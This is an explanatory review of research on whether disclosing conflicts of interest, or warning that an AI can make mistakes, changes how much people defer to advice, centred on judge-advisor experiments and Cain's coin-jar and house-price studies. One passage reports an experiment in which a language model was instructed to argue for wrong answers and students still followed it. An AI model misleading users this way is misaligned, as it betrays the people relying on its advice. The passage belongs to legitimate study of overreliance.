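# How Disclosing Conflicts of Interest and Fallibility Changes Deference to Advice

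## What a disclosure is supposed to do, and how deference is measured

Advice often comes with a warning about its source. A financial advisor who recommends a fund may have to tell her client that she earns a commission on the sale. This is a *conflict disclosure*, a statement that the advisor has a *conflict of interest*, meaning that she gains if the client does something other than what is best for him. A chatbot that answers a question about medication may show a line below the answer stating that it can make mistakes. This is a *fallibility notice*, a statement that an advisor or system can be wrong, whatever its interests. Lawmakers, professional bodies and companies use both because they want the *advisee*, the person who receives the advice and decides, to defer less where deference is unwarranted.

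Disclosure of conflicts of interest has often spread after scandals. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes how this happened in the United States. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, sometimes with the same clients, and the Securities and Exchange Commission required auditors to disclose what each client paid and for which services. Less than a month before the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed it still rated it a "Buy" or "Strong Buy", and Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in fees over the years. Business television channels came to require analysts to state their conflicts on air. Medical societies disagreed about drug companies' gifts to doctors, but most agreed on disclosure.

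Supporters argue that disclosure narrows the gap between what the advisor knows and what the client knows, so the client can treat the advice more skeptically. The US senator Philip Hart held in 1975 that disclosure was enough in politics, since voters could then decide for themselves whether an interest had swayed an official. Disclosure is also easy for advisors, who can carry on as before once they have disclosed. The journalist James Surowiecki complained in 2002 that this explained its sudden popularity. Fallibility notices are just as easy to adopt. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people use AI advice, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) count general warnings among the measures that organizations can most readily deploy.

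### Bias and noise

A commission and a tendency to slip up distort advice in different ways. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, treats a forecast as a sum:

estimate = truth + constant bias + random error

A commission adds to the bias in advice by pushing it in the same direction every time, so averaging the answers of ten advisors on the same commission would not remove it. In the simplest case, a fallibility notice is about random error, or noise, where one answer is too high and the next too low, with no pattern the user can see.

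Bias and random error call for different remedies. A buyer who knows that an agent's valuations run 30 too high should subtract 30 and then treat the result as he would any other valuation. A user who knows that a chatbot's figures miss by about 30, as often above as below, can't tell which way to adjust them, so he can only rely on them less and on his own judgment or another source more.

### The judge-advisor experiment

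To find out whether people make such corrections, researchers need to measure how much advice changes their answers. The usual design is the judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant gives a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. In Yaniv's first study, 30 undergraduates estimated the years of 15 historical events, including the opening of the Suez Canal. A student who first answered 1905 might see that "advisor K" had answered 1830, and could then revise. A computer picked the advice at random from earlier students' answers. Participants were not shown the correct dates, and they earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

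The standard measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the advisee moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts with an estimate of 100, is advised that the answer is 160, and settles on 118 has moved 18 out of a possible 60, which is a weight of 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. A student who went from 1905 to 1885 on the Suez question would have moved 20 years out of a possible 75, a weight of 0.27.

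That was also the mean weight in Yaniv's study, and it was too low. The students and their advisors were about equally accurate, so giving the two opinions nearly equal weight would have produced better estimates. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate that the best average weight was 0.44. His explanation for the shortfall is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the advisor's. As this would predict, students who knew more history gave the advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33). Even this limited use of advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45.

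These students had received no warning. When people already give advice too little weight, a notice that leads them to give it even less moves them further from the best answer. An experimenter who records only that the notice reduced deference will miss this harm.

Much advice, such as a diagnosis, is a choice rather than a number. In these cases, researchers often count how many people switch from their first answer to the advisor's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list this "switch fraction" and weight of advice as the two measures that separate influence from mere agreement.

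### How much weight advice deserves

Whether a given weight is too high or too low depends on how accurate each party is. Take the case in which neither estimate has a bias and the two errors are independent. An advisee who puts a weight *w* on the advice, and 1 − *w* on his own estimate, ends up with an error variance (the average squared error) of

(1 − *w*)² × own error variance + *w*² × advisor's error variance

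The weight that makes this sum smallest is

best weight on advice = own error variance / (own error variance + advisor's error variance)

Suppose the advisee's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the advisor's have a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the advice is 400/500, or 0.8. If the advisee then learns from a notice that the advisor's standard deviation is really 20, the weight should fall to 400/800, or 0.5. An advisee who ignored the notice and kept the weight at 0.8 would have a typical error of about 16.5 instead of 14.1.

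An advisee who had already assumed a standard deviation of 20 should not change his weight, because the notice contains nothing new for him. One who had feared a standard deviation of 40 should *raise* his weight, from 0.2 to 0.5. So an unchanged weight does not always mean that the notice failed. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found that the warning did not change medical students' diagnoses, and suggested that the students' opinion of the system was already so low that it could hardly fall further. To call a null result a failure, one has to show that people were relying too much on the advice beforehand and that the notice contained information they lacked.

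Small departures from the best weight also reduce accuracy only slightly. Yaniv's students gave advice an average weight 0.17 below the best one. He calculated that adding 0.17 to the weight of each piece of advice would have improved their accuracy by only 3 to 6%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. A warning that shifts the weight slightly may therefore matter less than one that stops people from consulting a good advisor or leads them to drop a bad one.

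An advisee who knows that advice is biased should correct it before weighting it. In the earlier example, the standard deviations were 20 and 10, the first estimate was 100 and the advice was 160. If the advisee knows that a commission has inflated the advice by 30, he should treat it as 130 and move 0.8 of the way there, to 124. Measured against the original 160, his weight on the advice is 24/60, or 0.4, which looks as if he simply discounted it. But if the advice had been 120, the same correction would reduce it to 90 and his final estimate would be 92. He would have moved away from the advice, which no reduction in its weight, even to zero, could produce. Yaniv's formula for the weight is well defined only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. That held over 95% of the time in his study, but his advisors had no reason to slant their answers. When advisors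 have conflicts of interest, the distance between the final estimate and the truth is a safer test of whether a disclosure helped.

Disclosures seldom state the size of the bias, so the client has to guess it. Kuhn's *Don't just debias* points out that subtracting an estimate of a bias adds the error in that estimate to the variance. If the client's guess at the effect of the commission has a standard deviation of 20, the variance of the corrected advice rises from 100 to 500, and its best weight drops from 0.8 to 400/900, or about 0.44. A client who learns only that a commission exists should therefore subtract something and give the corrected advice less weight.

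### Trust, reliance and verification

*Trust* is the advisee's belief that the advice is accurate or given in good faith. *Reliance* is how much the advice changes his decision, whatever he believes about it. People rely more on advice they trust, but as Ibrahim and colleagues note, they also follow a system to save time or effort.

How likely people say they are to follow advice can differ widely from how often they follow it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, with a language model. All the students read beforehand that the advisor might not always be correct, and they learned the right answer after each conversation. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against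 each student's first answer, and 61% of the group switched to the model's answer. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, these students rated the likelihood at 2.5 out of 7.

The students' uncertainty explains part of that gap. For the fifth conversation, Jones and colleagues chose a question the student felt unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance. In the fourth conversation, on a question the students had answered with confidence, only 35% of those who disagreed with the same model switched to its answer. People who know little about a question have reason to give some weight to even a mediocre advisor, as the formula for the best weight implies. That reason does not extend to an advisor that has been wrong all four times, and the students' low ratings suggest that they had noticed the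 errors.

They were less sure of the cause. They rated honest errors and instructions to mislead as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), though the model did have instructions to mislead. Someone who cannot tell error from intent does not know whether to give the advice less weight or to correct for its direction. When there are only two options, correcting for a consistently misleading advisor means choosing the one it did not recommend.

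A third thing to measure is *verification*, which means checking advice against another source before acting on it. Blanchard and colleagues divide it into attempted and successful verification, since a user may look an answer up and still miss the error. They also separate both from skepticism, the recognition that an answer may need checking. A user can be skeptical but too busy to check, or can reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, six examined verification, and only two examined skepticism. When a warning fails in such a study, it is often unclear whether people overlooked it, believed it but did nothing, or checked and found nothing.

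*Overreliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting correct advice. Lawyers overrelied when they filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented, an incident that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. But counting such errors answer by answer can mislead. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe that teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. They also observe that the teams' most damaging errors are wrong answers that people accepted, which suggests that people follow it too much.

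A made-up example shows how both can be true. A person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70. If the person can't tell which of the AI's answers are right, he does best to follow it every time, getting 70 questions right and accepting 30 wrong answers. If he instead follows it on 80 questions chosen at random, he will accept about 24 wrong answers and reject about 14 right ones, getting about 62 questions right. Most of his errors look like overreliance, but he would get more questions right by following the AI more often.

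Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own judgment, and compare it with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the lost payoff into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A *standing notice*, which is the same for every answer, can at best reduce reliance loss. It doesn't help users identify the wrong answers unless it prompts them to check.

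These measures suit a single recommendation better than a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's influence builds up over many turns, that users keep some parts of an answer and discard others, and that questions about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer to score against. They propose recording how much of the system's text remains in the user's final draft, whether users click on sources, and how things turn out later. Few disclosure experiments record any of these, and most of the evidence concerns numerical estimates and choices between fixed options.

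### Three conditions for disclosure to work

Cain sets three conditions that a conflict disclosure must meet. The advisee must be able to estimate whether and how much the conflict has influenced the advice. The advisee must also be able to correct for that influence. Finally, the disclosure must not have harmful effects of its own that the advisee leaves uncorrected.

Estimating the bias is hard in itself. The client would have to know how seriously his advisor takes her professional duties, how much the commission tempts her, and how temptation leads to slanted advice. Cain argues that most people misunderstand the last of these. They picture deliberate dishonesty, whereas research on conflicts of interest finds that the bias is more often unconscious. A client who believes his advisor is honest may then see no reason to discount her advice. Even a client who makes a fair estimate has to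 adjust for it, and people find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it.

Cain wrote about conflicts of interest, but the conditions also apply to fallibility notices. Users need some idea of how often the system errs on the kind of question they have asked, and a bare statement that it can make mistakes does not give them that. They also need something else to rely on, such as their own knowledge or a source they can check. Finally, the notice must not lead them to reject correct answers.

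A disclosure that fails the third condition can leave people worse off than no disclosure. Suppose an advisor's commission leads her to inflate a valuation by 30, and a client who doesn't know about the commission accepts the figure. If she discloses the commission, he subtracts 15. His error falls to 15 if she gives the same advice as before. But if she responds to the disclosure by adding another 20, the valuation is 50 too high, and his error after subtracting 15 is 35, larger than the 30 without disclosure. Advisors in Cain's experiment with jars of coins did inflate their advice further when they had to disclose.

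## How disclosure changes the advice that conflicted advisors give

Economists had a theory of advice from interested parties two decades before that experiment. In the model from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an advisor knows something that an advisee does not and sends him a message about it. The advisee then makes a decision that affects them both. They prefer different decisions, and each knows what the other wants, so the advisee already knows about the conflict of interest.

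Crawford and Sobel proved that the advisor in this model will be vague. In equilibrium, when neither party could do better by changing only their own strategy, she divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range the true value falls in.

Suppose a jar holds anything from $0 to $40, with every value equally likely. The advisee wants his estimate to be exactly right, the advisor wants it to be $4 too high, and each loses more the further the estimate is from what they want. The advisor can't credibly report an exact figure, because she would add $4 if he believed it, and $8 if he subtracted $4 to correct for that. But she can credibly tell him whether the jar holds more or less than $12. His best estimate is then the middle of the range she indicates, which is $6 if she says less and $26 if she says more. If the jar holds exactly $12, she wants him to say $16,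 which is equally far from both estimates. With less in the jar she prefers $6, and with more she prefers $26, so she has no reason to lie.

If she wants his estimate to be *d* dollars too high, the dividing line between the two ranges falls at

20 − 2*d*

At *d* = 10 the lower range disappears and her advice is worthless. At *d* = 1 she can credibly distinguish four ranges, $4, $8, $12 and $16 wide. The advisee's typical error is about $3.70, compared with $7.00 at *d* = 4 and $11.50 with no advice. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that advice conveys more information, and the advisee does better, when the two parties' preferences are closer.

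An advisor with a known conflict therefore gives this advisee less detail, but she doesn't mislead him. He expects her to slant her messages and adjusts for it, so his estimates are right on average. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) cite the model in *The Limits of Transparency* when they grant that disclosure would probably work if advisors and advisees were perfectly rational and informed.

But Cain points out that the model covers only the situation in which the advisee knows about the conflict, and before disclosure he does not. Cain adds that the model's advisors are purely selfish, while most doctors and auditors also want to live up to the standards of their profession. The advisee in the model also knows exactly how far the advisor's wishes differ from his own, which a real disclosure seldom reveals.

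Disclosure could in principle make advice more or less extreme. An advisor might tone her advice down because she fears the client will dismiss anything extreme or think her corrupt. Or she might inflate it, through strategic exaggeration or moral licensing. *Strategic exaggeration* means inflating advice to offset how much she expects the client to discount it after a disclosure. Cain compares it to yelling louder at people who are about to cover their ears. *Moral licensing* means feeling freer to act selfishly after doing something creditable, such as disclosing.

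### The coin-jar experiment

Cain ran his experiment with George Loewenstein and Don Moore and published it in 2005. They recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and randomly made each one an advisor or an advisee. The students estimated the value of six jars of coins, which were worth between $10.01 and $27.06. In each round, an advisor examined a jar closely, knowing that its value lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled these reports and gave one to each advisee, who then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and wrote down an estimate. The students were anonymous and the shuffle set new pairs every round, so advisors had no reputation to protect.

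An advisee earned $5.00 if his estimate was within 50 cents of the true value. He earned 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if he missed by more than $5. The advisors' pay depended on the condition:

- With aligned interests, advisors earned money on the same scale as advisees, for the accuracy of the advisee's estimate. A note on the report told the advisee so.
- With a hidden conflict, an advisor earned $1.00 if the advisee's estimate was 50 cents to a dollar too high, and more for larger overestimates, up to $5.50 for anything over $5 too high. The report did not mention this.
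- With a disclosed conflict, the advisor's pay was the same as with a hidden one, but a line in large bold type right under her suggestion told the advisee that it depended on how high his estimate was.

Advisors also wrote down their own estimate of each jar's value, with a bonus of up to $2.00 for accuracy. This lets the researchers tell exaggeration from honest error. At the end, everyone received $7.50 plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

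The jars held $18.16 on average. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference between the hidden and disclosed conditions at least as large as the one observed, if disclosure had no effect.

| Mean per jar | Aligned interests | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict | *p*, hidden vs. disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 | .71 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 | < .05 |
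| Advisee's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 | .19 |
| Advisee's absolute error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 | < .01 |
| Advisee's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 | .052 |
| Advisor's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 | .07 |

Disclosure had a clear effect on the advice. Advisors with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they believed the jar was worth, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.10 more. Their own estimates hardly differed, so disclosure changed what they told advisees and not what they thought. (The analysis leaves out two suggestions by one advisor in the disclosed condition, who valued one jar at a cent and another at $4,000.)

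The advisees did resist. Disclosure added $4.00 to the average advice but only $1.33 to the average estimate. Neither the increase in the estimate nor the increase in the gap between advice and estimate (*p* = .11) was significant. Advisees' errors grew significantly, by about 30%. Their pay fell by about a fifth, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

With disclosure, the average estimate was $18.14, only two cents below the average true value. Estimates in the other two conditions were too low on average, yet individual estimates were further off with disclosure. Cain had predicted that disclosure would make the estimates more scattered, because advisees would fall back on their own poor guesses and each would have to decide how honest his advisor was likely to be. The standard deviation did rise, from $3.56 to $5.00, but this difference was not significant either.

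The average came out so close to the truth by accident, which exposes a flaw in the experiment. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. For a jar that held $27.06, advisors with aligned interests suggested $20.00 on average, those with a hidden conflict $24.90, and those with a disclosed conflict $27.75. An advisee who sensibly discounted the $27.75 figure moved away from the right answer. The flaw also explains why a hidden conflict did not seem to harm advisees. On average, honest advice was $1.68 too low, and advice with a hidden conflict was $2.00 too high.

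The researchers tried to correct for this by measuring advisees' errors against the average private estimates of the advisors with aligned interests, instead of the true values. By this measure, the errors were $3.41 with aligned interests, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. The correction reveals harm from the conflict, although advisees were not trying to match those estimates. Disclosure increased errors significantly by either measure.

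Advisees did not improve with practice. The researchers announced the true values after each of the last three rounds, but advisees earned slightly less in those rounds than in the first three ($1.35 compared with $1.64), while advisors earned slightly more. Neither change was statistically significant, and three rounds gave advisees little opportunity to learn.

### The house-price experiment

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports another experiment, which used a task that people are better at. Cain's dissertation gives the details. 126 advisors and 135 advisees estimated the sale prices of four houses near the Carnegie Mellon campus, which had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Advisees received a photograph, a map and a list of features such as the number of bedrooms and the lot size. Advisors also had tax assessments and the recent sale prices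 of comparable houses.

The researchers changed three other things. Each advisee kept the same advisor for all four houses, so an advisor could lose the advisee's trust. Advisors had to write out the disclosure by hand, which made it harder to overlook. Those with a conflict wrote that they were "required to inform" the advisee that their pay rose with the advisee's estimate. Finally, some advisors with aligned interests disclosed this while others did not, which let the researchers test whether disclosure had an effect when there was no conflict. They found no effect.

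Pay followed the earlier pattern, on a larger scale. An advisee earned $5.00 for an estimate within $2,500 of the sale price and nothing for one that missed by more than $25,000. A conflicted advisor earned $1.00 for an overestimate of $5,000, $1.10 for one of $10,000, and $5.50 for one of $50,000 or more.

Advisors in all conditions privately valued the houses at just over $200,000 on average, about $10,000 above the true prices. Those with aligned interests gave advice close to their private estimates, averaging about $204,500. Conflicted advisors suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. Disclosure significantly increased the gap between their advice and their private estimates, from $31,351 to $51,562.

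Advisees now discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, and since the advice was far too high, discounting brought them closer to the truth. They took off an average of $25,609, versus $11,216 when the conflict was hidden. But disclosure led advisors to raise their advice by about $19,000, and advisees took off only about $14,000 more. Their average estimate rose from $221,209 to $229,605, though the rise was not significant (*p* = .23), while the houses had sold for an average of $190,400. Advisees' pay per house fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87, while those with honest advisors earned $1.86.

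The drop in pay is stronger evidence of harm than the rise in the average estimate, but it shows only that fewer advisees came close to the sale price. An advisee who missed by $26,000 earned nothing, as did one who missed by $80,000. The data are inconclusive on whether the typical advisee ended up with a higher estimate.

As with the coins, learning the actual prices during the experiment made no significant difference. Cain doubts that it would help more outside the laboratory, where few buyers find out what the houses they turned down sold for. Agents, who deal with many clients, have more opportunity and reason to learn.

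The effect on advisors has replicated better than the effect on advisees. The catalog of FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, run by Sunita Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. Her advisors also gave more biased advice with disclosure, but she found little or no sign that advisees discounted the advice more, gave higher estimates or became less accurate. Advisees did earn less with disclosure when she combined her data with those of the original study.

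Advisors in these experiments had little to lose by exaggerating. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a later laboratory experiment in which clients could choose advisors by reputation. Without disclosure, the threat of losing clients kept advisors largely unbiased despite their conflict of interest, but once disclosure was introduced, their advice became self-serving. By contrast, Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduces bias where advisors believe that clients come first.

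### What disclosure does when the advice is held constant

In the experiments with coins and houses, disclosure changed both the advice and what the advisee knew. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, separated the two changes by using no advisors. He recruited 743 people online, mostly through websites such as Craigslist and Facebook and through Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and showed them small photographs of jars with the same values as in the 2005 experiment. Participants believed their advice came from people who had handled the jars, but Robertson gave them the average advice from the 2005 experiment for each jar. The participant who came closest to the true value most often won $100.

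Robertson first repeated the three original conditions. The average error, measured against honest advisors' private estimates, was $3.56 with aligned interests, $4.85 with a hidden conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one, close to the original $3.41, $4.52 and $6.20. This replicates the advisees' response to the advice but provides no new evidence that disclosure makes advice worse, because Robertson designed the experiment so that people in the disclosed condition saw figures that were $4.00 higher on average. The disclosure did not lead them to discount the advice enough to make up for the difference.

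People in the aligned condition, whose average error was $3.56, had also read that the advisor's interests matched their own. Two other groups received the same honest advice without that reassurance. The average error was $4.71 in the group that read no statement and $4.77 in the group that read that the advisor had a conflict of interest. Robertson warns that disclosure can hurt people whose conflicted advisors give accurate advice. In these averages, disclosing the conflict made almost no difference compared with saying nothing. The harm appears only in comparison with the group that received the reassurance, which a conflicted advisor could not truthfully give.

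Robertson also had some people guess without advice. They guessed $7.19 per jar on average, well under half the true value, and their average error against the private benchmark was $9.76. Even the most inflated advice, with an error of $6.49, was much better than none. He concludes that advisees in the coin experiment could choose only between bad advice and their own bad guesses, so a warning that led them to rely on their guesses instead could do little good.

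Robertson measures how much more the advisors knew by dividing the error of people without advice, $11.65 when compared with the true values, by the advisors' own error of $2.54, which gives a ratio of 4.6. This ratio is too high because $2.54 is the difference between the average value of the jars and the average private estimate, so overestimates of some jars cancel out underestimates of others. Measured jar by jar, the advisors' average estimates were off by about $3.30, which lowers the ratio to 3.5. The advisors' advantage is still large, so the correction doesn't undermine Robertson's argument.

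He argues that disclosure should work better when the advisor has a strong bias but knows little more than the client. His example is a stockbroker who earns a fee on every trade. Hardly anyone can predict which stocks will do well, so a client who ignores her tips loses almost nothing and saves the fees. A patient who ignores a surgeon avoids the surgeon's bias but also loses the surgeon's expertise. Applied to Crawford and Sobel's model, his argument implies that an advisee's loss from distrust depends on how good the advisee's own guess is, which he can't tell from the size of the conflict.

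Disclosing the conflict earlier or in more detail did not help much. When Robertson put the statement before the advice, the average error was $6.25 instead of $6.49. When he also told people how large the average bias was, their average error was $6.95, or $6.74 if they learned this before seeing the advice. This is some evidence against the idea that clients make errors mainly because they have to guess the size of the bias. Some people used the figure well, but others did badly, and the errors varied more than with the ordinary disclosure.

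A second opinion worked much better. With one biased and one honest advisor and no disclosures, the average error was $3.97. When both advisors disclosed their interests, it fell to $2.75, the lowest in the study, even though the biased advice in this group was more inflated. The order mattered somewhat, as the error was $3.56 when the honest advisor came first. Participants judged their own need for help poorly. Those without advice reported the most confidence (average rating 6.07), and those with two advisors who disclosed their interests reported the least (4.69).

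The fourth study in the 2011 paper supports this. As Loewenstein and colleagues summarize it, people who had only one piece of conflicted advice took it more or less at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. People who also had advice from someone without a conflict gave the conflicted advice less weight, but only if both advisors' interests were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased and the two opinions arrived together. These conditions will seldom all hold for clients outside the laboratory.

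### Strategic exaggeration or moral licensing?

Advisors may exaggerate strategically, inflating their advice to offset how much they expect advisees to discount it. Suppose a jar is worth $16, the advisee would guess $10 without advice, and the advisor wants him to say $21. If she expects him to give her advice a weight of 0.8 and his own guess a weight of 0.2, she has to suggest $23.75. If she expects a disclosure to lower the weight on her advice to 0.5, she has to suggest $32.

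This calculation works only if the weight the advisee gives the suggestion does not fall further as the suggestion rises. An advisee who finds $32 absurd may ignore it, and the advisor would then have done better with a lower figure. A purely strategic advisor may therefore respond to disclosure by exaggerating less.

Loewenstein and colleagues also object that an advisor who can earn more by exaggerating more should already have been doing so before the disclosure. In the coin experiment, advisors with a hidden conflict gave estimates only $3.32 above what they believed, though the pay schedule rewarded estimates up to $5 too high and did not penalize higher ones. They may have worried that higher figures would look implausible. They may also have felt bad about misleading someone. If guilt held them back, a disclosure that eased their conscience would free them to exaggerate more, as the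 moral licensing explanation holds.

Cain and colleagues tested the two mechanisms separately in the first two studies of their 2011 paper. The results on strategic exaggeration were mixed. Many of the advisors who changed their advice in response to disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected informed advisees to reject advice that was too obviously exaggerated. In the house-price experiment, disclosure raised the average of the advice and also widened its spread, as one would expect if advisors responded differently.

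The study of moral licensing asked people to judge the ethics of giving biased advice to mislead someone. They judged it less unethical if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for moral licensing. It is strong evidence about people's judgments, but the study did not measure what advice the participants would have given.

Support for moral licensing from other areas of psychology has weakened since then. The idea owes much to a 2001 paper by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, which Cain cites. In one of their studies, participants first chose the best of five job applicants. For some, the outstanding applicant was a white woman or a Black man, so choosing well also gave them evidence that they were not prejudiced. For others, all five applicants were white men. Participants then read about a second job, such as negotiating with building contractors or joining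 a police force with racist officers, and said whether it suited one gender or ethnicity better. Those who had been given the chance to show they were unprejudiced were more willing to favor men or white people for the second job.

In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated this study with 932 Americans, after peer reviewers had approved the plan. Choosing the Black applicant had almost no effect on preferences for a white police officer (0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations, depending on which participants the analysis included). For gender, the effect was the opposite of what licensing predicts. Participants who had had the chance to choose the woman favored men less for the second job, by 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations. This looks more like consistency than licensing, as if acting fairly once had led people to do so again.

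The other results that Xiao and colleagues review also give the theory little support. When several laboratories repeated another of Monin and Miller's studies, they found an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 among men in the original. Meta-analyses of the field put the average effect between 0.18 and 0.32. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, one estimate was 0.18 and another was slightly below zero. The typical experiment had about 130 participants, too few to detect effects of that size reliably. Effects were larger in studies where someone was watching, which may mean that people care more about how they look to others than about how they see themselves.

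These failures count less against the explanation of the coin and house experiments than they may seem to. Monin and Miller's participants had done something that could reflect well on them. The advisors could hardly take moral credit for disclosing, because the disclosure was printed on the form in the coin experiment, and the researchers ordered advisors to copy it out in the house-price experiment. But an advisor could still tell herself that the advisee now knows about her conflict of interest and can look after himself. Cain also describes this feeling, as the sense that "the audience has been warned", and it can arise even if good deeds don't generally make people behave worse.

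In this narrower form, moral licensing has better support than strategic exaggeration. It explains why advisors held back before disclosure and stopped holding back afterwards, and the judgments in the 2011 paper fit it directly. Strategic exaggeration also occurs, but strategic advisors sometimes restrain themselves instead, so it does not reliably raise the average. The case for moral licensing would be stronger if someone had measured the advice of advisors who knew about a disclosure but expected the advisee to ignore it. These advisors would have no discount to offset, so strategic exaggeration predicts no change in their advice. If they inflated it anyway, the disclosure itself would have freed them to do so.

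## Why people discount disclosed bias too little

In the coin and house experiments, advisees who learned about a conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not enough to protect themselves. To correct for a disclosed bias, an advisee has to notice the disclosure, judge how far the conflict of interest skewed this piece of advice, and adjust his estimate by that amount.

When people correct for a disclosed bias, the shortfalls at each step multiply. Suppose a commission leads an adviser to inflate a valuation by 30, and half of the clients notice the disclosure. Those clients guess that the inflation is 15 but subtract only 7.5, half of what they intend. The average correction across all clients is then 3.75, an eighth of the bias, even though each step falls short by only half.

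### Noticing the disclosure

Experimenters can make a disclosure hard to miss, but outside the laboratory people often overlook it. Some of the evidence comes from native advertising, paid material that looks like the articles around it. In *The Effects of Disclosure Format on Native Advertising Recognition*, fewer than one in ten participants recognized such material as advertising, though well-designed labels helped. Readers did better in *Native Advertising and Endorsement*, a survey of 598 consumers who saw a labeled advertisement in a blog, but 27% still thought a reporter or editor had written it. Neither figure applies directly to a doctor's spoken disclosure or a broker's form.

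Readers who do notice a disclosure often become more suspicious. In an experiment with 133 people, *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* found that labeling a blog post hurt the brand because the label made some readers realize the post was advertising. In the study of label formats, the few participants who recognized the advertising also thought less of the publisher. Better labels should therefore help some people. But the advisees in the coin and house experiments had the disclosure in front of them, so they must have made their mistake after noticing it.

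### Judging how far the interest bent the advice

People discount disclosed bias too little partly because they picture a conflicted advisor as a knowing liar. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) illustrate this picture with a doctor who knows that option A is best for her patient but recommends option B because it pays better. In their own account, the doctor sincerely puts her patients first. She asks what is best for them, finds that the answer is unclear, and concludes that it could well be B. They think that many doctors with ties to opioid manufacturers plausibly believed that the drugs were right for their patients' pain. On their account, this bias can affect advice most when the best choice is uncertain, which is also when the patient is least able to check the advice.

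Specialists' choices for themselves, which a fee is unlikely to sway, suggest that such biases can be sincere. The University of Utah's *When doctors admit bias, patients are more likely to trust them* (2016) cites a survey about early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation are similarly effective. If they had the disease, 79% of male surgeons said they would choose surgery, and 92% of radiation oncologists said they would choose radiation.

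Money can have a similar effect. In *When conflict of interest disclosures backfire*, a podcast by BETA, an Australian government behavioral economics team, Janine Bialecki describes an experiment in which people compared two paintings, one with the logo of a gallery that was going to pay them. They preferred that painting but insisted that the payment had not influenced them. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest at Cornell University, says on the podcast that the professional advisors in her experiments take offense at the idea that their advice might be biased. If a client asks such an advisor whether her commission affects her judgment, she will say no and believe it.

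People also make an exception for their own advisors. Cain cites 1998 research that found many people accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being affected. Most of them must be wrong about their own doctor, since doctors in general are other people's own doctors.

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose et al., 2021) describes a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. The hospital mailed letters to some patients whose physicians had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more, disclosing those ties before their appointments. Of the 1,276 patients surveyed after an appointment, 867 replied. Patients sent the letter knew more about their physician's ties, but they trusted the physician and the hospital as much as other patients did, and they did not miss or cancel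 more appointments. Adding information about the risks or benefits of such ties made no difference. Of the patients who remembered the letter, only 6% said it had affected their opinion of their physician.

This result doesn't prove the patients were wrong. An industry payment doesn't necessarily distort a particular patient's treatment, and some patients may have taken it as a sign of their doctor's standing. Finding another doctor also takes effort, which gives patients a reason to keep trusting the one they have.

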